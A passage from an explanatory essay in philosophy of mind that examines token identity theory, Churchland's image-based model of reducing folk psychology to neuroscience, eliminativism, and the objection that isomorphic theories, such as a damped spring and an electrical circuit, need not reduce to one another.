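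This doesn't quite establish a token identity. A dualist can agree that one person has both the oscillations and the awareness. To get to statement 4, we also have to assume that the awareness *is* whatever plays the role. In another way the conclusion is stronger than statement 4, because it is a one-way bridge law that covers everyone who has the oscillations.

### Is token identity trivial?

William Wimsatt complained in 1976 that if psychological kinds don't match physical kinds, about the only identity left is identity of "stuff", meaning that the stuff that has the psychological properties is the same stuff that has the physical ones. He reported that philosophers find this trivial, since people can reach it by common sense, without scientific data.

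Endicott replies that two theories may divide the same matter into different particulars. The US labour force in 2006 consisted entirely of matter, but it doesn't follow that physics or neuroscience includes any single thing that is the labour force and that the laws of that science can explain. Token identity requires both theories to refer to the same particular, not just the same matter.

Token identity could be false, so it is not trivial. We could always add up the physical particles that make up a labour force, but Endicott points out that such an aggregate may have no role in physics. *Token physicalism and functional individuation* raises a related problem in biology, where scientists often distinguish things by their function. Token identity seems to require a physical way of distinguishing them that doesn't mention functions, and there may not be one.

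Davidson could answer that, by his proof, any mental event that causes a physical event has a physical description. But that description might cover a region much larger than the neighbour. Only research can answer the separate question of whether neuroscientists recognise anything that is her belief.

### Beliefs without a part of their own

There is some reason to expect a mismatch between neural structure and folk psychology. In 1983 Stephen Stich listed cognitive models, from Terry Winograd's to Marvin Minsky's, in which no "naturally isolated part" underlies the expression of a single belief or desire. Endicott mentions semantic networks, in which several beliefs may share large areas of activity.

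Suppose the same network activity underlies the neighbour's belief that this bus is about to leave and her belief that the next one comes at nine. If each belief is identical with the whole of that activity, the beliefs are identical with each other. But a new timetable could make her give up one and keep the other, so they are two beliefs. Davidson's later view that events are identical if and only if they occupy the same region of space and time leads to a similar problem. If she formed both beliefs at once, through the same change in the same network, she would have undergone only one event.

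Two beliefs can share some neural structure and still be distinct brain states, just as two bus routes can share a road if they diverge elsewhere. Stich's point is a problem for token identity only if nothing in the brain distinguishes the two beliefs.

Endicott's reply relies on what he calls co-evolution. Neuroscientists already use psychological criteria to decide what counts as one brain structure, and psychologists revise their theories in light of neuroscience. Researchers in the two fields may keep adjusting their theories to each other's until they find a mechanism that both recognise as a single thing. He concedes that token reductions are rare and may be possible only where neighbouring sciences meet. As with the grain of mental kinds, this helps folk psychology less than scientific psychology, because the adjustments would change the theory being reduced. But failing to find a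 neural token for each belief wouldn't show that there are no beliefs. Terence Horgan and Michael Tye, who argue against token identity, think we can resist that conclusion.

### Are there any token beliefs?

Kimbrough's scheme treats the neighbour's belief as a particular thing that can have a name. Marcus, in *Why There Are No Token States*, denies that there is any such thing. He thinks believing something is like being red. A red chair shares its colour with other red chairs, but there is no further thing that is this chair's own redness. Likewise, the neighbour shares a state with everyone else who thinks the bus is about to leave, but there is no further thing that is her own instance of that state and could be identical with a token brain state.

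Marcus bases this on how states differ from events. Crossing a street takes time and can be interrupted, so a man trampled by a bull halfway across was crossing the street but never crossed it. Nobody can be interrupted halfway through believing something. If the neighbour believed from 8.10 to 8.14 that the bus was about to leave, she believed it at every moment in between, whereas no single second of a crossing is itself a crossing. We therefore ask how many times she crossed the street, but how long she has believed something. We do sometimes ask how many times a man has thought that his grandmother needs glasses, but Marcus says we are then counting the occasions on which it occurred to him, which are events.

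Marcus's most persuasive argument is about persistence. Anyone who knows what a kidney is can understand what it means to ask whether a woman still has the kidneys she was born with. But suppose Jones has always believed that Nixon was a genius. Is his present belief the same one he had last year, or an exact replacement? Marcus thinks nothing in our understanding of belief gives this question a meaning, though it would need an answer if beliefs were particulars.

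Marcus argues that beliefs need not be particulars to have effects. Jones's belief that Nixon was a genius upset his mother, and Smith's belief in the same thing did not. Marcus compares this with Smith's fair complexion leading to sunburn. That just means that Smith burns because Smith has fair skin, and nobody infers that complexions are extra things alongside people. In the same way, saying that Jones's belief upset his mother just means that he upset her because he believed that Nixon was a genius.

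A more serious objection is that grammar may not reveal what exists. Anthony Galton, whose work on verbs supplies much of Marcus's argument, thought that states and events were two ways of describing the same goings-on. "Jane was swimming" describes them as a state, and "Jane had a swim" as an event. Marcus replies that there is no thesis to assess until anyone who states token identity in terms of these neutral goings-on explains what they are and how to count them.

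Some philosophers do believe in things like the chair's own redness, which they call *tropes*. Marcus argues that tropes wouldn't rescue token identity, because an instance of a mental property can't be an instance of a physical property unless the two properties are the same, just as an instance of whiteness can't be an instance of blueness. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity*, Schneider also defines token identity in terms of property instances, and argues that physicalists who reject type identity can't appeal to it.

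None of this affects Davidson's proof, which is about events such as noticing and deciding. He said that his theory did not cover states if they differ from events. But the prediction rules are about believing and wanting, which are states. A defender of token identity can still say that the neighbour's *coming to believe* that the bus was about to leave was a neural event. According to Marcus, though, asking whether *believing* it is something physical is asking about properties, which brings us back to type identity.

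### Do mental properties do anything?

Jaegwon Kim's complaint is that token identity gives mental events a place in the physical world but leaves their mental properties with nothing to do. He argued in *The Myth of Non-Reductive Materialism* (1989) that anomalous monism makes the mental irrelevant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* derives the problem from four principles, which amount roughly to these:

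- Mental causes have physical effects.
- Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
- Mental properties are not physical properties.
- If an effect has one sufficient cause, it has no other, apart from coincidences such as two assassins firing at once.

The earlier argument about pain and cringing also applies to the neighbour's noticing, which seems to add nothing to the brain events that move her legs unless it is one of them. If token identity is true, it is one of them. But only the event's physical properties appear in the strict laws. Kim argues that we could redistribute the mental properties among events, or remove them altogether, and every event would still have the same effects. The explosion that destroyed the bridge was newsworthy, but its newsworthiness did nothing to the bridge. Perhaps being a desire likewise makes no difference to what an event causes.

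Davidson rejected the idea that events cause things *by virtue of* their properties. He held that causation is a relation between events, and that properties matter only to how we explain them. His critics then raised the same question about explanation, asking what the mental properties explain if the physical ones already explain the movement.

Davidson also appealed to supervenience. If two events differ mentally, they must differ physically, and their physical differences affect what they cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this seems to reverse the dependence, since the physical difference is supposed to account for the mental one. Supervenience also seems to imply that any event with exactly the same physical properties as a given mental event must have the same mental properties, which looks like the sort of strict law that Davidson's proof rules out. He suggested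 in reply that the dependence holds only when other things are equal.

Davidson's better answer is that mental and physical explanations answer different questions. If a woman waves, the brain activity that made her muscles contract explains why her hand went up, but to understand why she was *waving*, we need to know that she wanted to greet a friend. However, people also use beliefs and desires to explain plain physical movements. A decision to drink explains why a glass of water moves to someone's lips, even though the glass isn't acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that more work is needed to fit such cases into Davidson's answer.

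Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, criticise Kim's unstated assumption about when two events are identical. Kim and Davidson had disagreed about this from early on. Kim proposed that *a*'s being *F* is the same event as *b*'s being *G* only if *a* is *b* and being *F* is the same property as being *G*. By that standard, her noticing could be a neural event only if noticing were a neural property, so there would be no token identity without type identity. Davidson, by contrast, allowed one event to have many unrelated properties.

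Kim's argument makes token identity look inadequate as an explanation of folk psychology's success, though it doesn't show that mental events aren't neural events. When we use folk psychology's rules to predict behavior, we classify people by what they believe and want, and our predictions usually come true. If being the onset of a desire for water makes no difference to an event's effects, we need some other explanation of why the rules work, and token identity doesn't provide one. In *The Very Idea of Token Physicalism* (2012), Kim concludes that the view is "far too modest as a physicalism", and that any physicalist has to say how mental types are related to physical types.

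### Finding the next belief

If token identity is true, we can say that the neighbour's belief at 8.14 on Tuesday was physical and that it moved her legs, but we can't infer where to look for the same belief on Wednesday. The philosopher Drew Leder argued that we couldn't have evidence for the Tuesday identity without some identities between types, because we have to compare different cases to tell identity from coincidence. Davidson's defenders can protect the thesis by replying that an identity may hold whether or not we can discover it, but that doesn't help us find a belief in a brain.

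Davidson offers a comparison from logic. In a language that can describe its own grammar and some mathematics, we can pick out each true sentence by a grammatical description. But if the language is consistent, no grammatical description, however complex, fits all the true sentences and no others. He thinks mental events are related to physical descriptions in a similar way, though he warns against pressing the comparison.

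He did think rough generalisations were possible. If a certain kind of mental event has usually accompanied a certain kind of physical event, that is often a good reason to expect the same next time. A neuroscientist who has recorded pattern 17 on ten mornings when the neighbour believed the bus was about to leave can reasonably look for it on the eleventh, because the pattern has recurred. If the ten beliefs had been ten unrelated patterns, token identity would still be true, but the neuroscientist would not know what to look for.

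Kenneth Schaffner made a similar point about Kimbrough's own example. He objected that geneticists identify the lactose genes with DNA sequences that recur in many bacteria, rather than identifying them separately in each bacterium. Endicott replies that geneticists must still study particular organisms and their particular genetic material, or their theory would be useless. That is true, but a geneticist who has sequenced the genes in one bacterium knows what to look for in the next because the sequence is the same.

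## What did Churchland say neuroscience would have to reproduce?

Even if every belief is some brain event, it is still puzzling that rules about beliefs and desires predict behaviour so well. Paul Churchland's model of reduction would explain this, and it doesn't start from type or token identities. He introduced it in his 1979 book *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* and gave a compact version in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985).

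### Deriving a copy

On Nagel's account, scientists reduce an old theory to a new one by deducing it from the new theory and bridge laws. Churchland objected that most reduced theories are, strictly speaking, false. Real gases don't quite obey *PV* = *nRT*. Planets don't quite move in ellipses, and a falling stone's acceleration increases slightly as it nears the ground, although it is constant under Galileo's law. A valid deduction can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. So if these laws follow from a new theory and some bridge laws, the new theory or at least one of the bridge laws is false too.

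Physicists can often attribute a mismatch between an old theory and a new one to a simplifying assumption. For example, Newton's laws yield Kepler's ellipses if we treat a planet's mass as negligible next to the sun's. But this explanation fails when the old theory describes something that doesn't exist. Some early theorists thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. No true bridge law can link the pressure of caloric to the energy of molecules, because caloric doesn't exist.

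Churchland's solution was to stop supposing that anyone deduces the old theory. Physicists deduce a copy of it in the new theory's vocabulary, which he called an *image*. The reduction then has three steps:

1. Derive a set of principles from the new theory, together with any limiting assumptions. These principles are the image, and they contain none of the old theory's special terms.
2. Pair each term of the old theory with a term in the image, so that swapping the terms turns the image into the old principles.
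3. Judge how well the two match. If they match closely enough, conclude that the paired terms pick out the same thing.

Churchland's own illustration uses only letters. Suppose the old theory has two laws: every *J* is a *K*, and everything that is both *K* and *L* is *M*. The image also has two laws: every *A* is a *B*, and everything that is both *B* and *C* is *D*. *J* is paired with *A*, *K* with *B*, *L* with *C* and *M* with *D*. Since *K* appears in both old laws, *B* has to appear in the matching place in both new ones. We can't choose a new partner for *K* for each law, which makes the second step harder than it looks.

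The ideal gas law shows how this differs from Nagel's account. The kinetic theory gives *PV* = (2/3)*NE*, which has no term for temperature. Nagel thought the deduction still needed the premise that *E* = (3/2)*kT*, whereas Churchland treats the deduction as complete and the kinetic equation as the image. We then pair *T* with 2*E*/3*k*, and the substitution gives us the old law. So far, nobody has identified temperature with anything molecular. In Churchland's words, the old theory is "just the target of a relevantly adequate mimicry".

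Patricia Churchland, his wife and frequent co-author, says in *Mind-brain reduction* (1982) that an image would explain the old theory's success. If the new theory generates principles that closely parallel the old ones, it can account for whatever the old ones explained, and we can see why they worked as well as they did.

According to Churchland, neuroscientists would have to find neural properties whose roles are "systematic analogues" of the roles that folk psychology gives to believing and wanting. They wouldn't have to deduce that people would think in those terms, or that anyone ever used the word "belief". Churchland points out that molecular theory doesn't entail our concept of warmth either, and that demanding this would be asking physicists to do "predictive cultural anthropology".

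### From smooth to bumpy

Churchland wrote in 1979 that reduction "may be smooth or bumpy, or anywhere in between" (quoted in Rockwell 1998, *Beyond Eliminative Materialism*). A reduction is smooth if most of the old theory's principles have close counterparts in the image and the limiting assumptions aren't wildly false. Smoothness justifies the identity claim in the third step.

The reduction of temperature is near the smooth end. Churchland and Churchland write in *Intertheoretic Reduction* that mean molecular energy turned out to have all the causal properties that the classical theory ascribed to temperature. If two theories cover the same phenomena and have parallel laws, the natural explanation is that they describe the same properties. We therefore infer the identity from the reduction, whereas Nagel's bridge law was a premise of the reduction. Even this example is not perfect. Patricia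 Churchland notes that entropy, a single concept in classical thermodynamics, has no single counterpart in statistical mechanics.

Newton's mechanics is further along the scale. If we assume that everything moves much more slowly than light, special relativity yields laws that experiments can't distinguish from Newton's. The Earth orbits the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, Newton's formula for momentum, *mv*, and the relativistic one, *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), give values that differ by about five parts in a billion.

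But the two theories disagree about what kind of property length is. In Newton's theory a rod has a length by itself, whereas in relativity it has a length only relative to a frame of reference, and observers moving at different speeds will correctly measure different lengths. The Churchlands make the same point about mass, although many physicists now reserve that word for a quantity that doesn't vary between frames. A property that a thing has by itself can't be identical to a relation between the thing and something else. Churchland still counts this as a model case of successful reduction, even though the old properties can't be identified with the new ones.

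Phlogiston, which chemists also credited with giving metals their metallic character, is at the far end. Paul and Patricia Churchland say that Lavoisier's oxygen theory displaced it without reducing it, because neither phlogiston nor its laws could be reconstructed within the new theory.

Caloric fits this scale less neatly. The fluid does not exist, but Churchland thinks the theory of it gets "a moderately impressive reduction" within statistical mechanics. The pairs match each old term with the new term that applies in the same cases, which can work even if the old term is true of nothing. Rockwell compares the pairing to a joke in which someone asks a man whether he is Bob's cousin George, who made a million dollars in oil. The man replies that this is not exactly right, since his name is Jim, Bill is his nephew, and he lost $200,000 in steel. Each part of the reply corresponds to a part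 of the question, but nothing the questioner believed is true.

So deriving principles that mirror folk psychology would not, by itself, show that beliefs exist. We would also have to decide whether the match was close enough, and the Churchlands don't say how close it must be. Patricia Churchland thinks useful formal criteria are unlikely. In her view, whether scientists claim an identity depends partly on their habits, the confusion that keeping an old word would cause, and the chance of winning grants. She doesn't think this matters much, provided the new theory is better, but it matters more if we want to know whether people have beliefs.

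### An image of the prediction rule

One rule of folk psychology is that someone who wants *p*, and believes that doing *K* would bring about *p*, will do *K*, other things equal. Its image would be a generalisation about brains that doesn't mention wanting, believing or acting. In an invented example, *u* and *k* are patterns of neural activity, and the image might be that a brain in both state *W*(*u*) and state *B*(*k*, *u*) goes into state *M*(*k*), within certain limits. The terms of the rule and its image would pair up as follows.

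| Folk psychology | Invented neural counterpart |
|---|---|
| wants *p* | *W*(*u*): one circuit holds pattern *u* |
| believes that *K* would bring about *p* | *B*(*k*, *u*): a second circuit links pattern *k* to pattern *u* |
| has no overriding desire | the first circuit holds no rival pattern more strongly than *u* |
| does *K* | *M*(*k*): pattern *k* takes control of movement |

On Churchland's model, neuroscientists would have to derive this generalisation from a theory of how cells and connections work, not just observe that it holds. They wouldn't need a separate derivation for every desire anyone could have. Churchland and Churchland point out that physicists have derived only the basics of chemistry from quantum theory, and only approximately, yet we have good reason to think they could derive other parts if they needed to.

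The image would replace the phrase "other things equal", a vague exception for things like cramps, with more precise limiting assumptions, like the assumption that nothing moves at close to the speed of light. A good neural theory would also predict what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

The patterns *u* and *k* would have to stand in for propositions, since the rule works for any *p*. In a 1989 essay reprinted in Bermúdez's anthology *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006), Churchland observes that scientific laws use relations between many sorts of abstract objects, including numbers, vectors and sets. A list of firing rates is a vector, so the image could use relations between vectors where folk psychology uses logical relations between propositions, provided that the two sets of relations correspond.

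"Wants" and "believes" also occur in many other rules, and each must be paired with the same neural state in all of them. Churchland lists a law that anyone who fears that *p* wants *p* not to be the case. If *W* is the state paired with wanting, then a brain in the state paired with fearing *p* must also go into *W* with whatever pattern is paired with not-*p*. Other laws describe how people draw conclusions from what they believe, so *B*, or some broader state that includes it, has to support inference as well as action. A circuit that fits the bus example but none of these other laws would reproduce very little of folk psychology.

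The last row of the table raises a further difficulty, because the neighbour could catch her bus by running, cycling or waving at the driver, so no single sequence of muscle contractions corresponds to "catches the bus". In the 1989 essay, Churchland accepts that many different movements can count as one action and that our descriptions of behaviour already presuppose folk psychology. He answers that descriptions in science commonly presuppose a theory. Physicists, for example, now describe even their observations in relativistic terms. But a neural theory would still have to group the different movements before its conclusion could be paired with the rule's, so *M*(*k*) would probably have to be a state some way upstream of the muscles.

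If all of this worked smoothly, then on Churchland's model we could conclude that wanting is being in *W*. (Critics deny that even a perfect image would be enough to establish this.) If it worked only roughly, wanting might turn out to be, like Newtonian length, a useful approximation to something with a different structure.

### The predictor's brain and the predicted person's brain

So far, the image concerns the person whose behaviour we predict. The 1989 essay also contains an idea about the brain of the person making the prediction, and the two ideas are easy to confuse.

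Churchland was responding to what he considered the best objection to calling folk psychology a theory. The objection is that if we understand each other using thousands of stored laws, we should be better at stating them. Children anticipate what people will do before they can put any such law into words. Wolves and lions anticipate one another when they hunt, and presumably store no sentences at all.

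Churchland's answer draws on artificial neural networks. In the networks he describes, signals pass from an input layer of units through a middle layer to an output layer. The strength, or weight, of each connection determines how much one unit affects another. At first the network's answers are chaotic. Training runs it on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce its errors. Researchers had trained such networks to tell underwater mines from rocks by their sonar echoes and to pronounce written English.

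After training, typical examples of a category produce similar patterns across the middle layer, and odd examples produce patterns further from these. Churchland calls the central pattern a prototype. The network can sort new examples by how close they are to it, although it stores no rule that defines the category. Churchland then suggests that our understanding of human action may consist of "one or more prototypes of the deliberative or purposeful process". Explaining why the neighbour ran would mean recognising her as someone pursuing a goal, without deducing her action from laws.

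Churchland offered this as a suggestion and admitted that he could say little about what the prototypes contain. He presumed that they depict typical combinations of beliefs, desires and preferences, roughly those he had earlier tried to express as laws. The difference is in how the predictor's brain stores them.

None of this implies that the neighbour's own neural states follow an image of the rules. A network that recognises mines has learned something about mines, but a mine contains nothing like the network's prototypes. A brain can also learn a false theory as easily as a true one. An eighteenth-century chemist trained on phlogiston theory would presumably have stored it in his connections too, but that would not have made it true of burning logs. Churchland himself suggested that our brains store folk psychology in trained connections, and in the same essay he still hoped to see its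 laws and the states they describe "replaced entirely". These views would be inconsistent if storing the laws implied that they were true of us.

Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that the predictor's categories match the neighbour's. In another 1989 passage, which Rockwell quotes, Churchland warns that training may have many equally good end points, "all of them carving up the world in quite different ways". Two predictors could then be equally accurate about the neighbour while dividing her mental life into different categories, so at least one would be using categories that don't match hers.

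The distinction is easy to miss because people predict others' behaviour and also have their own behaviour predicted. The neighbour's brain stores whatever she uses to understand the bus driver, and it also produces her own running. The term "folk psychology" adds to the confusion. Stich and Ravenscroft argue in *What is folk psychology?* that the term is ambiguous, and one of the meanings they identify is a theory that people represent internally and use to predict behaviour. A neuroscientist could find that theory in the neighbour's brain without learning whether it is true of her.

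Some philosophers hold that we predict people by imagining ourselves in their place and seeing what we would decide. If so, accurate predictions would be some evidence that their brains and ours make decisions in similar ways, though not that either follows the rules of folk psychology. Churchland agrees that people learn a lot from their own case but denies that this can account for all their understanding of others, since people deaf from birth know a good deal about what hearing people can do. He adds that even a perfect miniature of the universe, which predicted everything correctly, would explain nothing, because we would then have two universes to explain.

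### Why Churchland expected a bad fit

Churchland argued in 1981 that folk psychology should be eliminated because it left much unexplained, had long stagnated and was isolated from the rest of science. He allowed that a successful reduction of folk psychology "cannot be ruled out" but had "little faith that its categories will find themselves neatly reflected" in neuroscience.

Learning is the most interesting of the gaps. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and rearranging beliefs. Churchland replies that a creature must first learn how to form and store beliefs, so forming beliefs can't be what learning fundamentally is. Infants and animals learn without language, and he thinks folk psychology can't even address how they do it. This objection goes further than his complaint about sleep, because it suggests that the theory is wrong about something it is supposed to cover. But it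 assumes that infants aren't born with a system for representing propositions, and Jerry Fodor believed they are.

Churchland argues that folk psychology has retreated as well as stagnated. People once thought that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous, and they stopped applying such terms literally to anything but the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years. But this retreat is weak evidence that the theory is false where people still apply it, because no longer attributing jealousy to the moon looks more like progress.

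In any case, Horgan and Woodward deny that folk psychology has stood still. They suspect that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained behaviour mostly by lasting character traits, and that people now pay more attention to the situation someone is in. People are also more willing now to attribute unconscious motives. Psychologists have used belief-like and desire-like states to make surprising predictions that experiments confirmed.

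Their historical reply about the gaps is particularly awkward for Churchland because it concerns his favourite example, the elimination of phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists tried to use the same factors to explain both why metals are shiny and ductile and how they form compounds. Lavoisier's theory, which eliminated phlogiston, covered only the compounds, and critics complained about the omission. Scientists were right to accept the theory even though it was at first narrower than its rivals in this respect.

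The gaps and stagnation in folk psychology also have little direct bearing on whether neuroscience contains an image of it. Newton's mechanics contains an excellent image of Kepler's laws, even though those laws apply only to planets and explain nothing about falling stones. Paul and Patricia Churchland say that one benefit of reduction is that it can vindicate a narrow theory within its own domain. Someone could therefore accept everything Churchland says about sleep and creativity and still expect the rules about wanting and doing to reduce smoothly.

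The third consideration does bear on it, because physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience fit together into a single account of how human bodies work, and in 1981 nobody could see how to fit beliefs and desires into that account. But Churchland could conclude from this only that nobody had yet found an image. In *Intertheoretic Reduction*, he and Patricia Churchland describe the indications as conflicting. They think we have better reason to expect an eventual reduction or elimination of psychology than physicists ever had with light or heat, because we already know that psychological phenomena arise from biological organisation. They leave open which of the two it will be.

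### Does a true theory have to reduce?

If Churchland was right that neuroscience contains no image of folk psychology's rules, Horgan and Woodward wouldn't be surprised, even if the search were limited to human beings, because nobody designed folk psychology to fit twentieth-century science term by term. But if Davidson is right about token identity, the neighbour's belief and desire could still exist and cause her to run, in accordance with the rule, even if nothing in neuroscience parallels that rule.

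They distinguish the principles of folk psychology from the claim that people have the beliefs and desires we attribute to them. If nobody had beliefs or desires, the principles could still be true in an empty way, as "all unicorns have horns" is true if there are no unicorns. They take Churchland to be attacking the claim that people have these states. To conclude that there are no beliefs because folk psychology does not reduce to neuroscience, he also needs the premise that beliefs could exist only if it did. Davidson's position is one way of rejecting that premise.

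Horgan and Woodward accept that science could count against folk psychology. They grant that folk psychology would be incompatible with our best theory of behaviour if, for instance, that theory turned out to be a radical behaviourism like B. F. Skinner's.

Cases from other sciences support them. *Intertheoretic Reduction* itself describes how physicists tried for decades, and failed, to reduce Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism to the mechanics of an invisible medium, the aether. Electromagnetism survived as a fundamental theory. The Churchlands could reply that nobody expects beliefs to be fundamental constituents of nature. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* offers a closer parallel, arguing that classical genetics failed to reduce to molecular genetics and that this gives us no reason to eliminate the classical theory.

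Robert McCauley objects to the comparison with phlogiston. In *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, he distinguishes theories that succeed one another at a single level of analysis from theories at different levels. Phlogiston and oxygen were rival explanations of combustion, so chemists had to choose between them. A psychologist and a neuroscientist studying the neighbour may not be competing in that way. This weakens the analogy, though theories at different levels can still conflict if one attributes behaviour to causes that the other shows do not exist.

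Churchland's closest answer to Horgan and Woodward is an argument against functionalists that he made before their article appeared. He imagines an alchemist faced with the new atomic chemistry. Alchemists believed that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. This alchemist concedes that there are no spirits but redefines "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state, whatever disposes a substance to shine, melt when heated and so on. Because many kinds of matter can be in that state, the alchemist can say that it doesn't reduce to atomic chemistry. This defence would save alchemy, and it would save phlogiston theory too.

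One could adapt this to token identity. A defender of phlogiston theory might say that each time a log "loses phlogiston", that event is some particular chemical event, even if no law links the two kinds of event. Churchland's lesson would be that this defence is too easy, because it can be made for terrible theories as well as good ones.

The lesson is fair, but it answers a stronger claim than Horgan and Woodward need. They infer only that folk psychology's truth is compatible with its irreducibility, not that it is true because token identity is possible. Showing that someone could defend a bad theory in the same way doesn't refute that. The cases also differ, because the log gains oxygen when the phlogiston theory requires it to lose something. To show that folk psychology is wrong in a comparable way, we would need evidence that the neighbour's brain does something incompatible with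 her wanting to catch the bus.

Rockwell also points out that Churchland expected better theories to replace even our best current ones, in a process that probably has no end. If being replaced by something better makes a theory false, then every theory is false, and calling folk psychology false is not much of a criticism. Rockwell concludes that theories have degrees of merit and that even alchemy got something right about reality. One can accept that merit comes in degrees without agreeing about alchemy. Folk psychology might end up at any of many points between temperature and phlogiston, and "beliefs don't exist" describes only some of them.

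In the 1989 essay, Churchland held that folk psychology gets whatever credibility it has from explaining, predicting and influencing what people do. Horgan and Woodward can accept that and point to folk psychology's successes. But Churchland can fairly ask them what explains those successes if nothing in the brain parallels its rules.

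## Is a neural analogue of the prediction rules a reduction of them?

Suppose neuroscientists did everything Churchland asked and used a theory of cells and connections to derive principles that match, term by term, folk psychology's rules about wanting, believing and doing. On Churchland's model, this match would justify concluding that wanting is the neural state paired with it. But two systems can match perfectly without being the same system, so critics ask why the neural principles would be more than an analogue of the rules.

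### One equation, two systems

Kenneth Schaffner raised this problem in 1967, when he wrote that hydrodynamics (the theory of moving fluids) and the theory of heat can have the same formal structure, yet nobody would claim that either reduces to the other. He was criticising Patrick Suppes, who had proposed that one theory reduces to another if, for every system that fits the first, we can construct a system with the same structure from one that fits the second. Having the same structure here means *isomorphism*, a one-to-one pairing that preserves the relations within each system. In *Structuralist Contributions* (2012), Bickle quotes Schaffner's conclusion that isomorphism is necessary for reduction but not sufficient.

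A weight on a spring shows why. Let the weight have a mass of 2 kg and the spring a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, and let a damper resist the motion with 4 newtons for each metre per second of speed. If *x* is the weight's distance from its resting position, Newton's second law gives

2*x*″ + 4*x*′ + 50*x* = 0

where *x*′ is the velocity and *x*″ the acceleration. Now connect a 2-henry coil, a 4-ohm resistor and a 0.02-farad capacitor in a loop. The voltages around the loop must add up to zero. If *q* is the charge on the capacitor and *q*′ the current, then, since 1/0.02 is 50,

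2*q*″ + 4*q*′ + 50*q* = 0

Both systems therefore oscillate at √(25 − 1), or about 4.9, radians per second, and their oscillations die away at a rate of 1 per second. If we pull the weight 10 cm from rest and release it at the same moment as we close the circuit with 0.1 coulombs on the capacitor, the weight's position in metres will always be the same number as the capacitor's charge in coulombs. After one full cycle, about 1.28 seconds later, the weight is 2.8 cm from rest and the capacitor holds 0.028 coulombs.

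| Spring | Circuit |
|---|---|
| position, *x* | charge, *q* |
| velocity, *x*′ | current, *q*′ |
| mass, 2 kg | inductance, 2 henries |
| damping, 4 newtons per metre per second | resistance, 4 ohms |
| stiffness, 50 newtons per metre | 1/capacitance, 50 per farad |

Physicists can derive the circuit's equation from electrical theory without using any mechanical terms. Swapping the terms in the table turns it exactly into the spring's equation. If a perfect match were enough for reduction, we should conclude that position is charge. That is absurd, because replacing the resistor with an 8-ohm one makes the circuit's oscillations die away twice as fast without changing how the weight bounces.

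The case of temperature is different because the gas law and the kinetic theory describe the same box of gas. *P* and *V* mean the same thing in both, so only temperature and molecular energy remain to be paired. Unlike with the resistor and the damper, we can't change one without changing the other, because heating the gas just is a way of speeding up its molecules.

Churchland can use this contrast. He and Patricia Churchland inferred identities from parallel laws where two theories cover the same phenomena, and the theories of springs and circuits don't. A neural image of folk psychology would at least describe the same person as the rules do, but parallel laws about the same person still don't establish an identity. If we installed the spring and the circuit in one car, the circuit wouldn't be the car's suspension, even if its charge always predicted the bouncing. The neighbour's brain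 could likewise contain a circuit that tracks what she wants, perhaps so that she can tell other people, but doesn't help make her run for the bus.

Some matches are much easier to get than the one between the spring and the circuit. Nespica (2014), in *On the Unity and Continuity of Science*, traces Schaffner's objection to a point Max Newman made in 1928: a collection with enough objects can match almost any structure if we can choose any relations between the objects. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, answers that a claim of isomorphism has no definite meaning until we say which relations the pairing has to preserve. The natural numbers can be paired one to one with the fractions, but no such pairing preserves their order, because there is a fraction between any two fractions and no natural number between 2 and 3.

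The relations that mirror the prediction rules should be causal, since the rules treat desires and beliefs as causes. This requirement excludes Newman's arbitrary matches (which are a bigger problem in artificial networks), but it doesn't exclude the circuit, because the circuit's charge and current causally affect each other, just as the weight's position and velocity do.

### Linking what the theories are about

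The philosopher C. U. Moulines worried in 1984 that a purely mathematical account of reduction would allow reductions between theories "completely alien to each other". He proposed that every kind of thing in the old theory must also be linked to something in the new one. He called these *ontological reductive links*, since a theory's ontology is what exists according to the theory.

Some links are identities. The particles in the classical theory of collisions are the particles of Newtonian mechanics. Other links pair a thing with something more complex. A rigid body corresponds to a system of Newtonian particles, and a Mendelian gene corresponds to a sequence of molecules together with the processes by which cells use it. Bickle adopted Moulines's condition in his 1998 book *Psychoneural Reduction* and thinks it answers Schaffner. Heat and moving fluids obey similar equations, but no link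 connects what the two theories are about. The same is true of the weight's position and the capacitor's charge.

Nespica tries the repair on a harder case. Two particles have the same total momentum before and after they collide, just as two people have the same total amount of money before and after one pays the other. The equations have the same form, and this time there is a physical connection, because people consist of particles. Nespica argues that it is the wrong sort of connection. The conservation of momentum in particle collisions isn't the reason people conserve money when they trade, and nobody could explain a sale using only the masses and velocities of particles. A useful link therefore has to be more than a fact about what something is made of. Knowing that the neighbour's brain consists of neurons doesn't by itself turn a neural principle with the right form into an explanation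 of why she ran.

The repair seems to undermine one of the main attractions of Churchland's model. He wanted to infer from a successful reduction that temperature is molecular energy. But if a derivation counts as a reduction only after we have linked temperature to molecular energy, we seem to have assumed the identity he wanted to infer.

Physicists could avoid this circle with gases. According to Nespica, scientists judge links mainly by what each theory is meant to apply to, which they can often know before any of the disputed identities. Physicists could start from pressure and volume, which both gas theories share, and infer the remaining identity from the match between the laws.

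For folk psychology, the shared quantities would be the neighbour's sensory input and bodily movements. Neuroscientists would still have to pair wanting and believing with neural states, and to recognise those states without relying on what people want.

Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, doubts that scientists can keep the two theories as separate as Churchland's model requires. Churchland wants the image to come entirely from the new theory's concepts, but scientists often use the old theory to develop those concepts. Until the late 1950s, as Endicott recounts elsewhere, geneticists defined a gene as the smallest part of a chromosome that can mutate, as the smallest part that can recombine, and as the part responsible for a particular character. These turned out to be different stretches of DNA. Geneticists named the last one the *cistron*, a term of molecular genetics that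 they arrived at by looking for something that does the job of a Mendelian gene.

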